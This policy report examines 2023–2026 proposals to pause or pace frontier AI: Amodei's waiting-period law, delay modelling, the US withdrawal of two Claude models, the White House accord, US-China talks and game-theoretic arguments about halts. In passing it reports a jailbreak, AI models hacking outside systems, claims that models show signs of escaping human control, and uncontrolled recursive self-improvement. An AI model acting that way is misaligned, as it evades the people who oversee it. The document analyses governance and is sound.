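On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law based on the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believed that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

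The outline has five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The outline would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and create a more general duty to pace frontier development.

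Amodei also wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would go further than any law the United States, the European Union or California had enacted by the end of 2025.

For the general duty to pace, Amodei preferred to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favoured capping the compute companies may use for AI research. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

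The dispute is about what officials can judge reliably. Someone has to decide whether a model's safeguards match its abilities, and Lifland thinks disagreement over that is unavoidable because so little is known about how to assess these risks. Inspectors could measure compute much more easily. A cap on research compute would also cover experiments that a limit on the final training run would miss. But a fixed cap doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

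The speed limit was the most specific proposal. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers would not be allowed to use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models, and an expert agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wanted to prevent what he called "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor does the same. He thought models could not do this yet but might be able to soon.

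Anthropic adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. That is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Reuters interpreted the gap as a sign of the pressure to keep up with rivals (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time.

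Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay. Its main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

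Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent early on the day he published the essay, although they had been volatile since the listing and other news may have moved them. This is limited evidence that a listed company can announce a short delay without its share price immediately falling.

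### How a waiting period would work

A waiting period needs a starting point that outsiders can verify. About three weeks before Amodei's essay, annawang (2026) suggested one in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The wait would begin when the auditor received the hash, and until it ended, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90, partly because some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups.

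The rule would cover any new model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model already causing damage.

Training could continue during the wait. According to annawang, blocking training would tempt developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Methods would also keep improving while training was paused, so the next run might produce a larger jump in ability.

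A hash can show which weights existed on a given day, but not that nobody used them. To check that, the auditor would need to see what the company's researchers were running, and embedded evaluators would have that access. The waiting period therefore depends on Amodei's proposal for evaluators.

### How much time the waiting periods would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a computer model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

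Both delays are longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn. They are still modest because staff continue their research during a wait, using the best model that has already completed its own wait, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland used the same group's modelling to estimate delays at earlier stages. He assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he called generous. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They fit well with Gould and Bostock's results, but this is not independent confirmation because both sets of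 estimates rest on the same modelling.

Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. A 60-day wait would gain about four months. Between the 14-day and 60-day estimates, each extra day of waiting adds about 1.9 days of delay. If that rate held for longer waits, which is a bold assumption, a one-year delay would require waiting about six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

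Anthropic's delayed training run looks even less important by this measure. Lifland's modelling suggests that putting off pretraining for six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's researchers can keep working on methods in the meantime. A six-week delay can still be a real commercial sacrifice.

Delay is only part of the purpose. A 14-day wait gives developers some time to find out whether a new model is misaligned before they let it work on its successor. The estimates do not measure that benefit. Lifland also sees value in practising the technique now, before anyone needs a longer wait.

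### Opponents of a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown in September. The Associated Press reported that some technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Meta's chief scientist had signed the staff statement two months earlier. The two positions are compatible, since the statement asks only for tools that somebody might use later, but the contrast shows that those signatures are weak evidence of what a company will accept. Meta's refusal would be a serious problem for a collective slowdown even if the other companies agreed.

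David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to suit itself and burden its competitors. Such critics could cite Amodei's September essay, in which he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Established companies have an interest in a slowdown that preserves everyone's current position, because a newcomer would have to catch up under the same limits.

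Other parts of his proposals fit the charge less well. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposed any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply with the federal rules. A company that mainly wanted comfortable regulation would probably ask for a single national law and protection from lawsuits.

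The waiting period would be especially hard on developers who publish their models' weights. A closed company can keep a new model from its own researchers for 60 days, but nobody can make people who download public weights wait. A developer of open models would therefore have to delay publication or stay below the rule's threshold. This gives open developers a legitimate reason to object, whatever Anthropic's motives.

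### Critics who wanted much more

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that it would take six more generations of Claude before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI from taking control, and that no progress happened during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half that because they allow for research continuing during the waits, so using their figure would strengthen his objection.

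Häggström argued that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. He supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), a proposal for a leading developer to stop and use the stop to alert everyone else. The writer Scott Alexander had recently argued against the idea. Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had criticised Alexander's arguments.

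Amodei and Häggström disagree mainly about whether Anthropic can make the technology safe. Amodei believes it can, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change his mind. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had removed its general promise to pause, which specified what would trigger it. Outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic would have to act on Amodei's statement, although it sounds stronger than the earlier promise.

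Lifland supported most of Amodei's principles and considered the essay a step in the right direction. But he thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He considered an international agreement necessary because the United States could not slow down for that long alone without losing its lead over China. He wanted American companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China they were serious, while the government negotiated. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he thought the companies should resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

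Mowshowitz objected to the strategy behind the essays. In Amodei's "race to the top", Anthropic adopts good safety practices, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. This works best for the leading company, but staying ahead also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei conceded. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he thinks the acceleration does more harm than the better practices do good. He agreed with Amodei that the states should keep their powers and that companies should remain liable.

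### How the requests compare with the 2023 letter

The table sets the requests and voluntary steps of 2026 beside the pause letter.

| Request or step | What stops or slows | For how long | Who checks | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No one named | All AI labs, by agreement or government order |
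| Staff statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not stated | Not stated | No one |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models for release; some research | Two weeks, with some work on hold for longer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Amodei's plan, September 2026 | The growth of capabilities, at a rate still to be agreed | Perhaps long enough to gain a year or two | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic for the first step; others if they agree |
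| Amodei's proposed waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days for each model | A government agency and embedded evaluators | Frontier developers under US law |
| Anthropic's own steps, November 2026 | The same use; pretraining of one model | 14 days for each model; at least six weeks for pretraining | Embedded evaluators | Anthropic |

The 2026 plans are much clearer than the letter about who would check compliance, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outsiders work inside their offices. This makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but it does not commit the companies to doing more.

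A waiting period also covers the use of models in AI research, which the letter did not address and which hardly mattered in 2023. But Amodei's waiting period allows training to continue at any size, so a developer could finish a model far larger than any before it and spend the 60 days preparing the next run with the previous model's help.

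## How governments responded in 2026

Company leaders argued in 2026 that they could not slow down together without help from governments. That summer the United States took two frontier models off the market for nearly three weeks, over their developer's objections. In the autumn President Trump signed a safety accord with six companies, and the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks about AI, but neither these agreements nor the summer removal limited training.

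### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are versions of the same model. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier and offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a smaller group. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

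The Commerce Department used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. This was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The rule applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic did not try to separate its users by nationality. Doing so in an evening would have been hard, since many customers build Claude into their own software and Anthropic has no direct contact with the people who use that software.

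Officials did not detail their concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the tip had apparently come from Amazon. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government had given it only verbal evidence.

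Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" (the risks of a technology reaching people who should not have it) that the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it restored access on 1 July.

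The order stopped people from using the two models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones. The provision that came closest to restricting research barred the company's foreign employees. A long order of this kind might slow the work of a developer with many foreign researchers, but this one was too short to tell.

A senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). This helps explain how the department could act so fast, but it also left the decision open to criticism as arbitrary. Transformer objected that officials had used no formal test and no agreed threshold, had waited until the model was already on sale, and might simply have wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under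 a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

The episode is the best evidence so far that a government can stop the sale of a frontier model. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake but obeyed it the same day, even though, by its own account, this meant recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If it was right, an administration that wanted to stop all new releases might already have had much of the legal power to do so.

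Export controls would not have given the government the power to stop training, because American employees who train a model in an American data centre and share it with nobody export nothing. The June order also applied to only one company, so its rivals could go on selling their models to its customers. To support a collective halt, such a power would have to cover training and apply to every developer at once, above a threshold they all knew in advance.

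### Government access before release

Less than two weeks before the order to Anthropic, Trump had taken a much gentler approach in an executive order issued in early June. That executive order directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework in which developers would give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the executive order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. An analysis in Just Security argued that the president could not have created one without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

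The Commerce Department then turned to an existing law. On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, suggested that the "chaotic" ban might be a preview of how the administration would really regulate AI. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but apparently without a formal order. For a few days at the end of June, the general public could use neither OpenAI's newest models nor Anthropic's, while Google faced no known restriction. The government had restricted the two companies by different means and without any plan for a joint pause.

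On 4 August, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to settle the terms of the framework. The government did not publish the terms, and smaller AI companies complained, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only". That description was fair in June, when a company that refused a request could expect an order. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether it fits the August framework, because they do not know what the companies agreed to.

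Secrecy would be a serious flaw in any arrangement meant to slow the whole field, because a developer willing to wait has to know that its rivals must wait too, and it cannot know this if the terms are unpublished. The framework also leaves out open-weight models and Chinese companies. One consultant told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for China's advanced open models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

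Access thirty days before release also comes late. By then the developer has finished the main training run and may already be using the model in its own research, the use that worried the companies most in 2026. To support a halt, officials would need access from the start of training and the authority to say no.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In American government documents since then, "super intelligence" has meant AI in general, not the far more capable future systems that OpenAI's founders or MIRI meant by superintelligence.

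The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia. The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

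1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

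The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and promised to follow them whether or not that happened.

The accord's four layers do not limit how fast a company may advance. They set no ceiling on compute and no waiting period. A company must fix any serious problem an auditor finds, but it can keep training while it does so. On this point the accord is less strict than OpenAI's own framework, which requires a halt at the critical level. It goes further than the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in July 2023, because it also covers training, while those commitments concentrated on tests before release.

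Zuckerberg signed the accord in the same month that he had pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, which suggests he did not regard the accord as one. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, thought Sacks was treating the matter as settled.

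The New York Times reported that day, as Basu noted, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Self-policing can miss this kind of failure, which the upper layers of the accord are meant to address. An outside auditor or a board committee might have taken the warnings more seriously than the executives did, provided someone passed them on.

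The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The leaders of five American developers and their main chip supplier could discuss a slowdown at these meetings, but agreeing to one would still risk breaking competition law, because a president cannot exempt companies from a statute by signing an accord with them. A collective halt built on the accord would need that exemption from Congress, a defined danger level at which work stops, and an outsider with the power to enforce the halt. It would also bind only American companies.

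### The dialogue between the United States and China

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI, but the United States issued no similar statement at the time, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade negotiations, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

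Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, and at its end both governments published what they had agreed. Their texts are nearly identical, which suggests diplomats had negotiated the wording. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House put the next meeting "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council put it "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", although the Chinese text still uses the term AI.

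Some people compared the channel to the hotline that linked Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. The hotline agreement of June 1963 did not limit any weapons, but less than two months later the same governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The hotline did not prevent them from agreeing on limits, and may have helped, but the limits needed a separate negotiation.

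The AI channel between the U.S. and China is not yet ready to use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what it would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A government that has lost control of a model also has reasons to stay silent, because a warning would reveal the accident and something about the model.

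Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York that month. He wanted the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) observed that he did not offer to slow development. He expected the two countries to keep competing.

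The September agreement resembles an early stage of the route to a halt that MIRI's researchers sketched alongside their draft treaty, but it covers only incidents, which governments report after they happen. To prepare for a halt, the two governments would have to tell each other about training runs before the runs start, and find a way to verify what they were told.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

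Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it was good to have "minimum guardrails". He added that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described a more definite result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. If so, the agreement extends the one Xi made with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it comes from the American side. The official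 Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

Neither account mentions the incident channel or an agreed list of incidents. A rule about military decisions also has little bearing on a halt, because it covers how armed forces use AI, and both countries could follow it while training models as fast as they liked. It might help indirectly if officials learned to trust each other by working out how to verify compliance, but they have not announced any checks.

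Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead, and guessed that China was many years behind in making its own chips. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counted chips among the large disputes that the two presidents left unresolved.

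Bessent saw no conflict between keeping the US lead and agreeing with China on safety. That is probably right for rules about military use, but a joint limit on training would either freeze the lead or let China narrow it, depending on the terms.

The talks may not last. The first session took place within the trade negotiations, so a breakdown over tariffs could also end the AI dialogue. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would all strain the relationship. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

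### Chinese warnings about losing control

In September, Chinese officials called the dialogue with the US an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In early November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Such standards could apply to a model before anyone offers it to the public, whereas China's 2023 rules set requirements for training data only for services offered to the public.

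That month, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

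The party uses Qiushi to explain its thinking to officials, so the essay makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders do not take the danger seriously. It also weakens a common American argument against a halt, that China would never consider one. But the essay does not amount to an offer to halt, and fear of AI does not always lead to restraint. American companies warned of extinction in 2023 and kept training larger models, and a government that fears losing control of AI may decide that it is safer to build the technology first.

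Xi's own remark in Shenzhen matters more, because he made it to the one foreign leader who could act on it, but it was very general. China is not known to have proposed a limit on training in 2026, or to have said what inspections it would accept. If it did either, other governments could at least find out whether an agreement was possible.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In its announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and the beneficial use of AI. Burnham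 will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

The G20 has two advantages as a forum for agreeing on a limit to frontier AI development. Every developer that Epoch AI had listed by mid-2025 as training with at least 10^25 operations is based in a G20 country, so a limit that its members kept would have covered them all. The group also brings American and Chinese leaders together every year, so Britain would not have to persuade China to attend a special summit.

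However, the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. The United States could reduce the compact to general principles or refuse to sign it, as it refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. Britain also refused to sign that statement, so its government has since changed course.

The proposed subjects would be useful groundwork, because a halt would need independent checks and the disclosure of incidents as part of verification. But a developer could not tell from a promise to keep humans in control which training run to cancel. To bring about a halt, the compact would also need a measurable limit, inspectors with access to data centres, and a consequence for any country that broke the limit, none of which is on the list that Burnham's office published.

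Britain is not offering to act first either. A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to the magazine Business Quarter. This order makes some sense, because few of the largest models come from Britain and a law there would bind few of their developers. But Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has its headquarters in London, so a British law on training could apply to part of its work. The law would also give Burnham an example to show the other governments.

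### What the new Congress may do

Neither the export controls nor the accord provides a general power over training, which in the United States only Congress can create. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Transformer analyzed the results and judged that AI had decided few races outside local contests, and that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

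Legislators could build on existing proposals. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft of the Great American AI Act. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the same week. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI suggested that Congress turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, an approach it called "reverse federalism". A national version of one such law, California's SB 53, would still not limit training.

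Amodei's outline of a law, published three weeks after the election, is the more relevant model for anyone who wants a slowdown, because it would cover training and internal use. Such a law could slow development and stop individual models, but a collective halt would require Congress to set a limit that took effect for all American developers on the same day. The president would also have to reach an agreement with China or accept that the American lead would shrink during the halt.

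Trump is the main obstacle to strong regulation of AI. On the day he met Xi, he said he opposed it and would not allow it. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each house, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Some might, because majorities of both parties' supporters think AI is developing too fast, according to an AP-NORC poll published in October.

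Congressional committees can issue subpoenas without the president's signature. From January, they could demand the terms of the August framework and the evidence behind the June order to Anthropic. If they obtained and published both, each developer would know for the first time what the government had asked of its rivals.

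## Whether a collective halt was ever within reach

A developer considering a halt has to guess what its rivals will do, which is harder when terms are unpublished and promises are unverified. Conditions for a collective halt were poor from 2023 to 2026. No government was willing to impose one at any point, though governments could have chosen differently. A six-month pause in the spring of 2023 would have been much easier to arrange and may have been possible.

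### When a promise to stop holds

Suppose a developer scores the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers:

| | All the others stop | At least one other continues |
|---|---|---|
| The developer stops | 4 | 0 |
| The developer continues | 3 | 1 |

Suppose a developer scores its possible outcomes from 0 to 4. Stopping scores 4 if all the others stop too, but 0 if any of them continues, because the developer loses its position and the world is no safer. Continuing scores 3 if all the others stop, because the developer wins the market but still faces the danger, and 1 if they don't. If p is the probability that all the others stop, stopping scores 4p on average and continuing scores 3p + (1 - p), or 1 + 2p. The developer should therefore stop if it thinks p is above 50 per cent.

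Suppose instead that continuing alone scores 5 rather than 3, so that it beats stopping together. Continuing is then worth 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from stopping. Each developer gains by breaking its promise whatever it expects the others to do, so no promise holds unless someone can punish a breach. Axios saw this prisoner's dilemma in the industry in 2026.

Whether AI developers are in that position depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Three months before the pause letter, Grace (2022) worked through some simple cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs one unit and a side that builds alone takes ten from the other, so each side builds whatever the other does. If building is certain to destroy everyone, neither side has a reason to build. If it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everyone, each side does best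 by copying the other, as in the table above. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) added that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

In Grace's made-up example, a side that builds alone gains 9 units if it survives and loses 11 if it doesn't, so building alone beats stopping together only if the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent. Above that limit, the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The example assumes that extinction is no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 8 per cent. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. That range includes values on both sides of the lower limit, so two well-informed executives could disagree about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

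A more detailed model by Grace even favours going slowly against a rival that puts everything into speed. In this example, AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, but the rival benefits from half of the other side's safety work, and that is worth more than a chance of finishing first. Grace doesn't consider these models good forecasts, but they show that a rival's racing doesn't by itself settle what a developer should do.

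It is harder for a developer to trust that all the others will stop when there are more of them. A developer might need 50 per cent confidence that five others will all stop. If each of the five stops independently with probability q, all five stop with probability q^5, which reaches 50 per cent only when q is about 87 per cent. A law that binds all five makes this easier, because the developer then needs only 50 per cent confidence that the government will enforce it.

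Verification would help too, since a developer that quickly learns of cheating can resume work before it loses much. If verification raises the worst score from 0 to 0.5, the developer needs only a one-third chance that all the others will stop, or about 80 per cent confidence in each of five others. A good use for the time gained would also reduce the confidence needed, by raising the score for stopping together.

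### The conditions at three dates

A collective halt is more feasible when few parties are involved, their compliance can be verified, governments are willing to make the halt binding on everyone, and there is a use for the time gained.

| Condition | Spring 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few enough parties | Yes. One developer had trained at GPT-4's scale, and the six or seven within reach of it were all American. | Doubtful. By mid-year, 12 organisations in four countries had probably trained models with at least 10^25 operations. | Doubtful. Five American developers matter most, but Chinese open models are only months behind and good models need less compute. |
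| A way to verify | Only for a short pause. Officials could have visited a few data centres, but nobody had that job. | Partly. Researchers had worked out how to inspect data centres, but the United States had repealed its reporting rule. | Partly. Evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised the same, but nobody inspects Chinese developers. |
| Governments willing to bind them | No. Britain declined to seek a pause, and the White House asked for voluntary promises. | No. The US government wanted to win the race. | No, but there has been some movement. The United States has blocked models and is talking to China, while President Trump opposes a slowdown. |
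| A use for the time | Partly. Governments had rules to write and researchers had GPT-4 to study, but nobody had a realistic plan for six months. | Mostly. Researchers had reasoning models to study and a draft treaty to develop. | Yes. Researchers have misbehaving agents to study, and companies have security problems to fix. |

As more developers built stronger models, a halt would have been more useful because researchers had more to study. But waiting also made a halt harder to achieve, because it had to include more parties.

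A short pause would have been much easier to arrange than a halt. The limit proposed in the 2023 letter would have restricted almost no one but OpenAI and Google, so each would have had to trust just one rival. It seems a pause until the autumn would have been feasible if officials had asked both companies for the same promise at their White House meeting that May and sent inspectors to a few data centres. This assumes that both companies preferred stopping together to continuing alone, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

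An indefinite halt would have been much harder to achieve. It would have needed permanent inspections and, within a year or so, China's participation. In September 2023 Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, told Axios it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role at Britain's summit.

### How good a chance 2023 was

The argument that 2023 was the best chance for a collective halt has four parts: there were few developers, they depended on one chip supply chain, they had committed little money, and the public supported a pause. The small number of developers and the small amount of money committed are the strongest points. A pause would have cost developers a small fraction of what it would cost now and threatened far fewer lenders and shareholders.

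The chip supply chain matters less to the comparison because Nvidia, TSMC and ASML were bottlenecks in 2023 and still are in 2026, so a government could use them at either date. Restricting new chips also works slowly, so it is more useful for a years-long halt than for a six-month pause.

People who think a collective halt had no chance in 2023 can point to the lack of verification, the lack of a government sponsor, the vague request and the rivalry with China. The vagueness was a real fault but easy to correct. Rivalry with China was a weak reason to refuse a six-month pause, because Chinese developers were too far behind to catch up in that time, but it was a much better reason to refuse an indefinite halt by American companies alone.

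The most serious problem was that no government sponsored a halt. A sponsor could have set the limit, checked compliance and protected OpenAI and Google from a competition lawsuit. But the fact that no government stepped in doesn't mean that none could have. The United States used existing law to make companies report on large training runs seven months after the letter, and used another law in June 2026 to take two models off the market.

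### What the polls found

Public support for a pause was high in 2023 and about as high three years later. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults on 3 April whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent said yes and 13 per cent said no. The question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity" but no one who disagreed, which probably raised the share who said yes.

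More neutral polls still found more support than opposition. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, lists a poll in which 58 per cent supported a six-month pause and 23 per cent opposed it. It also lists a Rethink Priorities poll in which, after reading arguments from both sides, 51 per cent supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. In an August 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI development, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

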